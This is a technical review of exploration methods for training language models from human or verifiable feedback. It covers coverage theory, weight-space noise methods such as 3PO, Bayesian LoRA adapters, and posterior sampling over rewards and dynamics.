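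Language models also differ from this setting because they give every token some probability, so a neglected response is normally improbable rather than impossible. The exception is when an algorithm cuts off the less probable tokens, as Asghari and colleagues do by sampling only from the top five. A response that needs the sixth most probable token at any point can then never be sampled, although another plausible policy might rank that token among its top five.

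The problem may be milder in language models. *The Coverage Principle* shows that training to predict the next token implicitly favours good coverage, and that as data grows, coverage improves faster than cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. Wagenmaker and colleagues regard this result as complementary to their own, since imitation can still fail to cover the demonstrator's actions when examples are few. So a point estimate is more likely to miss good responses to unusual requests than to a familiar one like the student's.

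### What happened when robots learned from a posterior

Wagenmaker and colleagues turned their theory into a training method for robots. They train an ensemble on resampled copies of the demonstrations and measure how much its members' predicted actions differ in each situation. They then train a single policy on the demonstrations, adding more noise to the actions where the ensemble's predictions differ more. None of their experiments used language models, and they list language as an open question.

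On sixteen simulated kitchen tasks, ordinary imitation initially succeeded 22.2% of the time and the posterior method 23.5%. Each policy then attempted each task 2,000 times, and the researchers used these attempts to train a model to predict which actions lead to success. When the robot sampled several actions at each step and took the one this model rated highest, success rose to 36.3% with ordinary imitation, 47.6% with uniform noise and 63.4% with the posterior method. On a real robot arm, the same procedure raised success at putting corn in a pot from 3 to 5 out of 20 attempts with ordinary imitation, and from 7 to 13 with the posterior method.

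A further experiment greatly weakens these results as evidence for exploration. On a simulated lifting task, the researchers used one policy to collect the attempts and another to supply the actions for the final choice.

| Policy that collected the data | Policy that supplied the final actions | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary imitation | Ordinary imitation | 68.1% |
| Ordinary imitation | Posterior method | 82.7% |
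| Posterior method | Ordinary imitation | 29.4% |
| Posterior method | Posterior method | 81.3% |

The broader policy helped by offering better actions to choose from at the end. It did not collect more useful data, and ordinary imitation did far worse when it relied on that data. The argument about raters concerns data collection, so it does not explain the benefit, at least on this task.

### What poor coverage costs in theory

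For language models, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs that the coverage argument tends to run together. One is the number of responses that receive feedback, and the other is the number that the model has to generate. They analyse a simplified language model that reweights the reference policy by a linear score of each response's embedding. The feedback is a numerical reward, although they note that their main algorithms extend to choices between pairs. They measure coverage by

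$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π* is the optimal policy under KL regularisation. If the optimal policy almost always gives the excellent answer and the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.001, C is about 1,000.

An algorithm that gets feedback on whatever it samples can need feedback on a number of responses proportional to C, up to a limit set by the rewards and β. Active exploration can remove this dependence, so that the feedback needed grows with the number of features in the embedding and the desired accuracy, but not with C. However, Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework that uses a reasonable amount of feedback still has to generate about C responses, again up to a limit.

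The proof uses a problem in which one of many responses is good and the learner does not know which. The learner can either keep sampling from the reference policy until it finds that response or search for another policy that makes the response more likely, and this search takes exponentially long when there are many features. The result holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the class, so having several policies helps only if one of them already gives the good response a relatively high probability, as the tenth policy did in the example.

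Foster and colleagues also propose an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that does not need a set of policies. It samples many pairs from the reference policy but collects feedback on a pair only when the difference between its two embeddings is unlike the differences for pairs that already have feedback. It then fits a reward model and uses it to filter further samples from the reference policy. The amount of feedback it needs does not depend on C, but the number of samples does. Since human answers usually cost more than generated text, SpannerSampling is a serious alternative to representing uncertainty about the policy.

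Foster and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no algorithm that sends raters unfiltered samples from policies of this class can be efficient in both feedback and computation. An algorithm that used a set of such policies would have the same limitation unless it also selected among their responses.

Long responses make coverage worse. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of each of 20 successive tokens, C is 2²⁰, or about a million. Foster and colleagues show that, if the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form, exploring step by step can make the required computation depend on the factor of 2 at each step instead of on C.

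### Rewarding novelty in one language model

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tried a related idea on real language models in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. Their language tasks used verifiable rewards rather than human choices.

RepExp averages the model's internal features over the tokens of a response to get a vector h. It then scores the response's novelty as hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ summarises the vectors of the responses it is compared with. Suppose there are two features, Σ starts as the identity matrix, and RepExp has already picked a response with features (1, 0). Another response with the same features scores 0.5, while one with features (0, 1) scores 1. The same formula measures the uncertainty of a linear model's predictions, so the score is closer to uncertainty about rewards than about the policy.

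The first experiments kept the language model fixed. It generated a large pool of responses, and the researchers counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, RepExp was over 50% more efficient than random selection on four of the five tasks. RepExp helped most on hard questions, but with the weakest models it made no difference or did worse. Like a reward ensemble, RepExp could only choose from the existing pool.

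In later experiments, Tuyls and colleagues added the novelty score to the reward during GRPO training, which changes the responses the policy produces. Using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they measured the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Compared with the model before this training, ordinary GRPO raised that chance for small k but lowered it for large k. The policy became more accurate on average but lost some of its rarer correct responses. RepExp largely prevented this loss. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 80 samples from the RepExp policy did as well as 256 from the ordinary GRPO policy.

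This is good evidence that coverage limits language models in practice and that training can improve coverage. But RepExp improved it with one policy, by comparing that policy's responses with each other, so the result doesn't show that disagreement among several policies would help.

### Whether online training widens coverage by itself

Online training might make this unnecessary, since responses that were once rare can become common as the policy learns. The policy can also learn towards an excellent answer it has never produced. For example, if raters favour an apology in one email and a definite deadline in another, the policy may learn to include both.

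Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, make this precise for online DPO, assuming choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They define coverage through features, requiring the policy's responses to vary in the ways the optimal policy's responses do. They prove that if each batch is large enough, every update improves coverage and so makes the next batch more informative, even without deliberate exploration.

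Online DPO can need far fewer choices than offline DPO. Let C now be a measure of how poor coverage can be, R the size of the region containing the policy's parameters, and ε the desired error. Leaving out constants and some other factors, offline DPO needs C/ε² choices, while online DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 choices offline and about 3,700 online.

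Coverage still matters because of the condition on batch size, which requires the first batch to contain roughly C choices. Online training amplifies what the early responses reveal, so if they reveal nothing about what makes the excellent answer good, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Kim and colleagues also show that taking half the responses from a fixed distribution, designed to vary the features as much as possible, removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. This solution again uses more varied responses rather than several policies, although constructing the distribution requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt.

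Online training can also make coverage worse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds. The analysis assumes the reward function is known, not learned from choices.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The gradient for each response depends on its probability as well as its reward, so it is larger for the common, fairly good response than for the rare, best one. After a small step, the average reward is higher but the best response is slightly less likely.

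In this example the loss is tiny and soon reverses. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the best response also starts with a probability of at least 1/6 but becomes exponentially unlikely, while the average reward keeps rising. Training then stalls for a very long time, even though a handful of samples from the original model would have included the best response. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the original model, because a penalty weak enough to allow the eventual improvement is too weak to prevent the loss.

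The remedy in their theory also needs only one policy. It periodically resets the reference policy to the latest policy and strongly penalizes moving away from it. If each stage of training is accurate enough, the policy's probability of giving an optimal response never falls below half the original model's on most prompts. Asghari and colleagues similarly penalize departures from a moving average of recent policies, so their algorithm may already have some protection.

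Researchers disagree about how far training gets beyond the original model in practice. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), some find that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards adds real capability, while others find that it mostly concentrates probability on responses the original model could already produce. Even with good coverage, the policy may not yet reflect what the reward model has learned, which is a separate source of regret.

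### More samples or a higher temperature

In the ten-policy example, a single policy that gives the answer a probability of 0.001 would need about 175 samples to match the 16.1% chance that the ten policies reach with sixteen. That is eleven times as much text, but generating it may well take fewer resources than training and storing ten language models. The gap is much larger for rarer responses. If nine policies gave the answer a probability of one in a million and the tenth still gave it 0.1, sixteen samples from the mixture would include it 15% of the time, while one of the nine alone would need about 160,000 samples to match that. Multiple policies therefore have the clearest advantage when the probabilities they give a response differ by a very large factor, and it is unclear how often plausible language models differ that much.

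Raising the temperature requires no extra compute, but it makes every unlikely token more likely, including the bad ones. Suppose the excellent answer needs one unusual token with probability 0.001 and 100 ordinary tokens with probability 0.99 each, with one alternative token at each step. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the unusual token's probability to about 0.01 but lowers each ordinary token's to about 0.955, so the chance of getting all 100 ordinary tokens right falls from 37% to 1%. Overall, the excellent answer becomes about 3.5 times less likely.

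Tuyls and colleagues compared several ways of sampling responses to mathematics problems, again with verifiable rewards. Choosing novel responses from a pool sampled at temperature 1 worked better than choosing at random from any of the pools, including one sampled at 1.5. Choosing by novelty did not help with the pool sampled at 1.5, probably because incoherent responses also look novel. It did help at that temperature when the sampler discarded tokens much less likely than the most likely one. A higher temperature can therefore be useful if something else keeps the text coherent.

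## Placing a distribution over the language model's weights

The ten-policy example assumed that the policies were already available. The most direct way to obtain them is to keep a probability distribution over the language model's weights. Each set of weights drawn from this distribution defines one policy, which is then used to write a whole response.

Two research groups placed a distribution over the language model's weights during reinforcement learning in 2026 and found improvements over training with a single set of weights. Both used verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics problems, so they had no reward model and no uncertainty about rewards. Their experiments therefore tested the distribution by itself, not alongside a reward ensemble.

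### Why changing the weights differs from raising the temperature

Changing the weights can alter each token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) separately, so unlike changing the temperature, it can change the order of the tokens' probabilities. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adding 2 to only the last token's logit changes the probabilities to 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45.

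The new weights also stay in place for the whole response, whereas temperature sampling makes a fresh random choice at every token. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, argue that many small independent deviations can derail a long chain of reasoning, while a model with altered weights follows one consistent approach. In the late-assignment example, a draw that favours formal wording would favour it in the greeting, the apology and the closing line.

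*Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) supports this with a different source of variety, a smaller model from the same family. Adding this variety to GRPO improved results significantly, while adding more token-level randomness helped little.

### How 3PO learns a distribution and draws from it

In August 2026, Venkatkrishna and colleagues introduced Perturbed Parameter Policy Optimization (3PO), which learns the distribution over weights during reinforcement learning. It uses an optimiser called IVON. An ordinary optimiser adjusts one value for each weight, but IVON learns a normal distribution for each, with mean m and variance

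$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}$$

Here h is an estimate of the loss's curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its mean. A weight with a large h therefore gets little noise. The small constant δ comes from weight decay, and λ sets the overall amount of noise. To draw a model, the algorithm adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each weight's mean.

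In the main experiments, h started at 0.001 for every weight. With λ at 10⁹, the starting standard deviation is therefore about 0.001. Storing the distribution takes no more memory than using AdamW, the usual optimiser, which also keeps two extra numbers per weight. Storing ten separate language models would take much more memory.

3PO trains the policy with GRPO. Each response in a group gets a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response fails, all the results are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

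The three variants of 3PO all use sixteen responses per problem but divide them differently:

- B3PO draws one model per training step, which writes all sixteen responses.
- M3PO draws four models, each of which writes four responses. It treats each set of four as a separate group and averages the resulting gradients.
- C3PO also draws four models that write four responses each, but it compares all sixteen in one group.

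Suppose one of four drawn models solves a problem every time and the other three never do. In M3PO, each model's four responses form a group with identical rewards, so the policy learns nothing. C3PO pools all sixteen responses, four of which are correct. Each correct response gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the policy learns from the difference between the models.

The models that write the responses in C3PO differ slightly from the policy it updates, so it has to correct for the mismatch. It leaves a response out of the update if the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the model that wrote it falls outside the range from 0.5 to 2. In an early version without this correction, the reward barely rose during training.

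This filter may discard some of the responses that make the approach attractive. In the ten-policy example, the tenth policy was 100 times as likely as the others to give the excellent answer. If the policy being trained resembled the other nine, the ratio would be 0.01 and the update would leave the answer out. That would probably matter less with human feedback, because a rater could still compare the answer with another, and the reward model could learn from the choice regardless of which model wrote it.

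### What 3PO gained in mathematics and coding

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained two open models, Olmo-3 7B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared 3PO with ordinary GRPO and with three methods that encourage variety without changing the weights. One adds a reward for entropy. Another, Polaris, raises the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 once entropy falls to 85% of its starting value. The third, KL-Cov, penalises changes to tokens whose probability and estimated benefit rise together, since those tokens tend to lower entropy. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct, averaged over six benchmarks.

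| Method | Olmo-3 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.04 | 32.72 |
| GRPO | 42.99 | 45.37 |
| GRPO with entropy reward | 42.44 | 42.98 |
| GRPO with higher temperature (Polaris) | 41.47 | 45.78 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 42.29 | 45.12 |
| B3PO | 42.73 | 46.19 |
| M3PO | 43.22 | 46.39 |
| C3PO | 44.04 | 46.88 |

C3PO did best on both models, but it beat GRPO by only 1.05 points on Olmo and 1.51 on Qwen. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for each Olmo score and 0.4 for each Qwen score, so the Olmo result would be weak evidence by itself. In a repetition on Olmo with three random seeds, C3PO beat GRPO with all three, by 0.89 points on average, which makes the result more convincing.

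Some of the lead could come from the optimiser, since the GRPO runs used AdamW and the 3PO runs used IVON. B3PO controls for this because it also uses IVON but draws only one model per step. C3PO beat B3PO by 1.31 points on Olmo and 0.69 on Qwen, which suggests that comparing responses from several models helped. Using two models per group gave almost all of the benefit.

The gains were largest on the hard AIME problems, which fits the coverage argument, under which variety should help most when the original model rarely produces a good response. In coding, C3PO also did best, and the 3PO methods reached GRPO's final reward in the first half of training.

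To see whether 3PO explored more, Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared the training runs problem by problem. They counted a problem as rescued if a method produced at least one correct response where GRPO produced none, and as lost in the opposite case. M3PO and C3PO kept rescuing problems throughout training, while B3PO's advantage faded in the later steps. The methods that did not place a distribution over the weights did not rescue more problems than they lost, and Polaris lost significantly more than it rescued. Its higher temperature led to many responses with no recognisable answer. The entropy reward kept responses well formed, but the variety it added was mostly wrong answers.

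The later rescues are weaker evidence of exploration than the early ones. By then each method has trained a different policy, and a better policy solves more problems whether or not it explores more.

### How much noise, and does learning it matter?

C3PO is sensitive to the amount of noise, and the right amount depends on the model. On Olmo, it beat GRPO at only one of the three levels tested, a starting standard deviation of 0.001. At about 0.003, training collapsed and the final score was zero. At about 0.0003, the score was 41.42, below GRPO's, although Qwen did well at this level.

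One version of the algorithm removed the randomness in token sampling. It drew a new model for each of the sixteen responses and always took that model's most probable token, which is close to pure Thompson sampling. Training was very unstable. C3PO needs variety both from using several models and from sampling tokens randomly within each one.

C3PO does almost the same amount of computation as GRPO, but each step took about 1.5 times as long because current software generates text most efficiently from a single model.

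Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested whether the noise has to be learned. They replaced the separate standard deviations with one fixed value of matched size, which they call isotropic noise. The average on Olmo fell to 42.12, below the 42.99 of ordinary GRPO, so adding random noise of the right size was not enough in this experiment.

Why learning the noise made so much difference is hard to explain, because the learned noise also starts out isotropic. IVON keeps 99.99% of its curvature estimate at each step, so after the 559 steps of mathematics training the estimate is still weighted about 95% toward its starting value. Even after the supervised training that preceded reinforcement learning, fewer than 8% of the curvature values had moved by more than 10%, and starting from those values made no clear difference. Perhaps a small share of weights with unusual curvature has a large effect.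 Part of the 1.9-point gap between learned and fixed noise could also be chance, since the repetition with three seeds covered only GRPO and C3PO.

In February 2026, Bai and colleagues had more success with noise of a fixed size. Their method, which resembles B3PO, adds Gaussian noise to the weights at each step, generates all the responses with the noisy model and uses them to update the clean model. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.005 worked well. That is more than ten times 3PO's starting noise for the same model, although Bai and colleagues usually add noise only to the feed-forward layers, where they found it worked best.

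The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues report how often a single response is correct, while Bai and colleagues focus on the chance that at least one of up to 256 responses is correct. Fixed noise tends to raise that chance while slightly lowering single-response accuracy. With Qwen3-4B, for example, the chance of success in 256 attempts rose from 72.0% to 72.5%, while single-response accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.9%. On the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the chance of success in 256 attempts rose by 2.7 and 3.7 points.

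When collecting feedback, a selection rule picks from a set of candidate responses, so the chance that at least one is good is often the more relevant measure. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, fixed noise beat ordinary GRPO on this measure when the set contained sixteen or more responses, and Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen.

Bai and colleagues also compared weight noise with a range of temperatures. With weight noise, the model solved 81.6% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, against 72.7% with the best training temperature. They attribute the gap to the length of the responses, which averaged nearly 2,000 tokens, because consistency should matter more in longer reasoning. The evidence for this is limited, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the gap amounts to fewer than three of them. The lead also did not consistently grow with response length. It was 0.6 points on AIME 2025, where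 responses were about 1,000 tokens long, and 2.2 points on a benchmark with slightly shorter responses.

In the ICML version of their work, Bai and colleagues add tests on Llama 3.1 and on science and coding problems unlike the training data, and report that the method works there too.

### Distributions over a small part of the model

A distribution need not cover all of a model's weights. Many engineers fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

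$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and A has eight rows, the correction has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many as W₀. Bayesian versions of LoRA put a distribution over these parameters and leave the rest of the model fixed.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during fine-tuning. ScalaBL learns a distribution over just eight numbers per adapted layer and uses A and B to turn them into changes to the full matrix. Training-Free Bayesianization starts from a finished adapter and adds as much noise as it can without reducing accuracy by more than a set tolerance. The comparison also included ensembles of ten separately trained adapters.

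When the only aim was to match the model's stated probabilities to its actual accuracy, these methods were hardly better than temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number after training. But on a reasoning task with few training examples, they gave better uncertainty estimates than a single adapter. This advantage disappeared as the training set grew, as expected of epistemic uncertainty.

An active-learning experiment comes closer to the problem of choosing what to ask raters. The model had to match a graph to one of four equations. It started with ten labelled examples, and in each round the algorithm requested labels for the ten examples the model was most uncertain about. All the Bayesian methods except one based on the Laplace approximation predicted held-out answers better than the single adapters did. However, the Bayesian methods selected examples by disagreement between drawn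 models, while the single adapters selected them by entropy, so the benefit could come from better predictions, better choices of examples or both. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the model didn't have to write a good response for anyone to judge.

The extra computation can be small. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports greatly improved calibration for models of up to 30 billion parameters, with about 1.2 times the training computation of ordinary LoRA. Averaging the predictions of ten drawn models, as Samplawski and colleagues do, makes every prediction slower. Generating candidate responses for a rater would avoid this slowdown, since each response needs only one drawn model.

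Adapters can also become alike during reinforcement learning. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) trained five adapters on one frozen model to search for better solutions to open mathematical problems, using rewards computed by a program. They added an exploration bonus based on how much the adapters disagreed about the next token. They measured this disagreement with the entropy decomposition described earlier for reward ensembles, applied to tokens. A response counted as uncertain if the average disagreement was high across the 7% of its tokens on which the adapters disagreed most.

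Because all five adapters learned from the same responses, they became nearly identical within two or three training passes. On a problem about packing circles into a square, their average disagreement fell below 0.00001. Riaz and colleagues prevented this with a regulariser that pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the input, which kept disagreement at about 0.02. The full method found a better solution than a single-adapter baseline on three of four problems, but the margins were below 0.5% and each result comes from one random seed.

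The regulariser makes disagreement between the adapters harder to interpret. It pushes them apart regardless of how tightly the data constrain them, so they may disagree even where there is ample training data. Without it, though, they agree even where the data do not determine the answer. The fixed prior networks in the reward model of Asghari and colleagues largely avoid unwarranted disagreement, since training can override them where there is feedback.

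An epinet would offer the same mechanism for a language model. In 2022, Osband and colleagues added one to a pretrained language model to choose examples for fine-tuning. For a policy that writes text, an epinet could add a correction to the logits, with the epistemic index drawn once per response. Training the epinet would be harder than for classification, because there is no single correct next token to compare its output with.

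### Is the noise epistemic uncertainty?

Venkatkrishna and colleagues call IVON's distribution over the weights an approximate posterior, and the formula for its variance resembles that of a Bayesian posterior. IVON minimises the average loss of models drawn from this distribution plus a penalty, weighted by 1/λ, for moving away from a prior distribution. Minimising this sum would be a standard approximation to Bayesian inference if the loss came from a probability model of the data and λ equalled the number of observations.

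Neither condition clearly holds in 3PO. GRPO's loss is designed to increase reward and does not describe how probable the observed data are. The value of λ, 10⁹ for Olmo, is far larger than the number of training problems, 17,000. Setting λ to 17,000 with the same curvature would make the noise about 240 times as large, and roughly tripling it was enough to make C3PO collapse. Counting every token generated in training instead would give at most about 1.2 billion, but thousands of tokens share a single reward, so they are far from independent observations. In practice, researchers tune λ until training works well.

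The best version of the method that Bai and colleagues tested is even less like a posterior. It adjusts the noise during training, adding more when the model is confident and its responses resemble each other. This is a sensible way to restore variety, and it raised the chance of success within 256 attempts from 77.1% with fixed noise to 79.5%. But a posterior would normally narrow as the model learned, which is also when responses tend to become more confident and alike.

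A dispute about random noise in pretrained models raises the same question. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) sampled thousands of random changes to a model's weights, kept the versions that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers to new problems by voting. The method was competitive with GRPO. They concluded that many task specialists lie close to the weights of a large pretrained model. If so, sampling nearby weights would produce policies with different abilities, as in the ten-policy example.

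Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they do not depend on changing the weights. They kept the weights fixed and made each version of the model by adding a random number to each token's logit. Like weight noise, these numbers stay the same throughout a response and can change how tokens are ranked. On 500 mathematics problems, this method raised Olmo's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of random changes to the weights. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

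A random preference for certain tokens contains no information about what the training data leave open. If it works as well as random weights, the benefit comes from variety, selection and voting, and there is no need to interpret the weights as plausible hypotheses. Dufour and colleagues also showed that the two are so similar because small weight changes affect the logits almost linearly. A linear approximation reproduced about 90% of the changes in which token was most probable.

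This is strong evidence about random noise at test time, but weaker evidence about 3PO. Dufour and colleagues did not train the models on the responses, and they used labelled examples to discard bad versions. Temperature sampling with voting also did well in their experiments, reaching 77.7% on the same mathematics problems, but raising the temperature during training helped little or did harm in 3PO's comparisons. Running C3PO with random token preferences instead of random weights would show whether a distribution over weights matters during training.

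Other recent methods also aim for variety without estimating what the data leave uncertain. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* (2026) puts the noise into an embedding that the model receives as input. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) samples a group of altered policies, takes one response from each and rewards agreement with the majority. Rewarding agreement would be counterproductive here, because the excellent answer in the ten-policy example comes from a single policy whose answer differs from the majority's.

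Whether the noise is epistemic matters little if it is used only to generate varied candidates, because raters can recognise a good response however it was produced, and a reward ensemble can be used to choose which pairs to show them. It matters much more if an algorithm uses disagreement between policies to choose the pairs. Disagreement caused by noise of a fixed size does not go away as raters answer, so the algorithm could keep requesting comparisons it no longer needs. A direct test would be to collect choices on one kind of prompt, such as emails to professors, and check whether the sampled policies come to agree there while still differing on prompts that raters have not seen.

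## Keeping separate beliefs about rewards and about how a conversation unfolds

An older design keeps one posterior over rewards and another over the dynamics, meaning what happens after each action, but no distribution over the policy's weights. The algorithm draws a hypothesis from each posterior and computes the policy that would be best if both were true. It does this twice to get two policies, which differ only because the sampled rewards and dynamics differ. It then lets both policies act and asks a rater which behaved better.

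### Dueling Posterior Sampling

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced this design for problems with a short list of states (the situations an agent can be in) and actions. The agent learns the dynamics mostly by counting how often each action leads to each state. Suppose an action can lead to two states and has led to the first three times and to the second once. If the prior adds one to each count, the expected probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, and the posterior narrows as the counts grow.

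Learning the rewards is harder because the rater only chooses between two whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), so the algorithm has to infer which actions led to the choice. It assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. It then counts how often each trajectory takes each action in each state, and fits a Bayesian linear regression to the differences between the two trajectories' counts.

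Suppose the assistant asks the student a question and then writes a tailored email in one conversation, and writes a generic email immediately in another. If the rater prefers the first conversation, a regression with a simple prior gives the question and the tailored email +0.125 each and the generic email −0.125. One comparison isn't enough to separate the effect of the question from that of the tailored email. Now suppose that, in a second comparison, the rater prefers the generic email alone to the question followed by the same generic email. If the generic email counts as the same step each time, the estimates become −0.14 for the question, +0.21 for the tailored email and −0.21 for the generic one.

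The question now has a small negative reward, but the conversation that contains it still has the highest total reward. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how often it leads to a tailored email, and that frequency is part of the dynamics.

With S states, A actions and T steps, Novoseller and colleagues prove that expected regret eventually grows no faster than S√(2AT log A), so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The guarantee holds only in the long run because the proof relies on the sampled dynamics having converged. They expect convergence to be quick, since the agent observes every transition directly but learns about rewards only through the rater's choices.

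They tested the algorithm on three small simulated problems with simulated raters. One was RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions. One action leads easily to a small reward, while reaching the large reward requires repeatedly choosing the other. Over 100 runs, the algorithm clearly beat an earlier preference-based method that explores by acting at random, and it was competitive with a version of posterior sampling that received the numerical rewards.

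Novoseller and colleagues also discuss the main alternative, a posterior over the policy's parameters, which Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2012. They argue that such methods usually need more data, or expert knowledge to choose the parameters, because they extract less from each observation. This is a reason to represent beliefs about the world rather than about the policy, but the argument predates fine-tuning of large language models, where pretraining already supplies a good policy.

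### Adding old comparisons and imperfect raters

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to the usual situation in fine-tuning, where engineers already have a set of comparisons and can collect some new ones. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), aims for the best final policy. It is therefore judged by simple regret, the reward that the final policy loses relative to the optimal one. This measure does not directly penalise poor behaviour while comparisons are being collected.

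PSPL also models the competence of the rater who produced the old comparisons. Let θ be the true reward parameters, ϑ the rater's belief about them, and φ(τ) a list of features of trajectory τ. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to what the rater believes:

$$P(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\,\langle \phi(\tau_0) - \phi(\tau_1),\, \vartheta\rangle}}, \qquad \vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta, \tfrac{1}{k^2} I\right)$$

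Here d measures how deliberately the rater chooses, and k measures how much the rater knows. With d = 0 the rater picks at random, with d = 1 the usual Bradley-Terry probabilities apply, and with d = 10 the rater almost always picks a trajectory they believe is better by 1. If politeness truly has a weight of 0.5, a rater with k = 1 has a 31% chance of believing its weight is negative. A deliberate rater with that belief will prefer the ruder email nearly every time, so repeating the question won't reveal the mistake.

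Before collecting new data, PSPL uses the old data to update a normal prior over rewards and a Dirichlet prior over dynamics. In each round, it draws two pairs of rewards and dynamics, computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies and updates both posteriors. After the last round, it outputs the best policy for the most probable rewards and dynamics.

PSPL is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling, which looks for the best option by testing the current favourite against a challenger. The usual version redraws until the challenger differs from the favourite. PSPL instead makes two independent draws, so they give the same policy more often as the posteriors narrow. In a deterministic environment, two copies of one deterministic policy behave identically, so comparing them provides no information.

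For a fixed amount of old data, Agnihotri and colleagues prove that simple regret after K rounds is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of a trajectory. Quadrupling the number of new comparisons therefore halves the bound. Their proof that the bound also falls exponentially with the number of old comparisons is less convincing, because it treats every old comparison as if it visited every state, whereas real conversations cover only a few of the possible states. The term for the rater's ignorance also has the opposite sign from the one the derivation supports, so in the formula less knowledgeable raters appear to make fewer mistakes.

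Exact posterior updates are intractable here, so the practical version fits the parameters twice per round to randomly altered data. Each fit keeps any given new comparison with probability 0.75 and any given old one with probability 0.6, and shifts the prior by a random amount. The two fits serve as two newly trained members of an ensemble.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this version on RiverSwim and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 1,000 old comparisons, PSPL had lower regret than both Dueling Posterior Sampling started from the same data and an optimistic algorithm that used no old data. Regret fell further when the simulated rater was more deliberate or more knowledgeable. PSPL needs d and k as inputs, and k is practically impossible to estimate from one rater, who supplies only one set of beliefs. But PSPL beat the other algorithms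 even when the researchers gave it wrong values.

The most realistic test was image generation. The old data were 50,000 human choices between pairs of images, but during online learning a formula combining two automatic quality scores replaced the human rater. Each trajectory consisted of the 50 noise-removal steps that produced an image. In five runs, PSPL's sample images scored higher than those from Dueling Posterior Sampling, and its training took 3.7 hours versus 3.5.

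This test gives little evidence about whether representing uncertainty about the dynamics helps. The rule for moving from one step to the next was known, and the second posterior covered only the size of the predicted noise, divided into ten ranges. The policy predicts that noise, so the posterior did not describe how anything outside the policy responds. None of the experiments compared PSPL with a version that kept uncertainty about rewards but used a single estimate of the dynamics, and none used a language model.

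### When a language model faces unknown dynamics

The dynamics within a single response are known. *From r to Q* (2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the next state is always the old text with that token added. Because data can't change this rule, every draw from the posterior over dynamics would be identical, and the joint design would reduce to Thompson sampling over rewards. For single-response tasks, which most exploration research studies, the joint design therefore offers nothing that a reward ensemble can't represent.

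A conversation can have several turns without its dynamics being uncertain. *DRIFT* (2026) trains models to correct their answers over several attempts, and after each wrong attempt the program adds a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again". It is uncertain whether the model's next attempt will be right, but learning to predict the message would not help it.

Replies from a person or an external tool provide evidence for updating the second posterior. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) treats the user's next message, or the result of a call to another program, as the environment's transition. A student may answer a question, ignore it or leave, and a search tool may return a useful page or an error.

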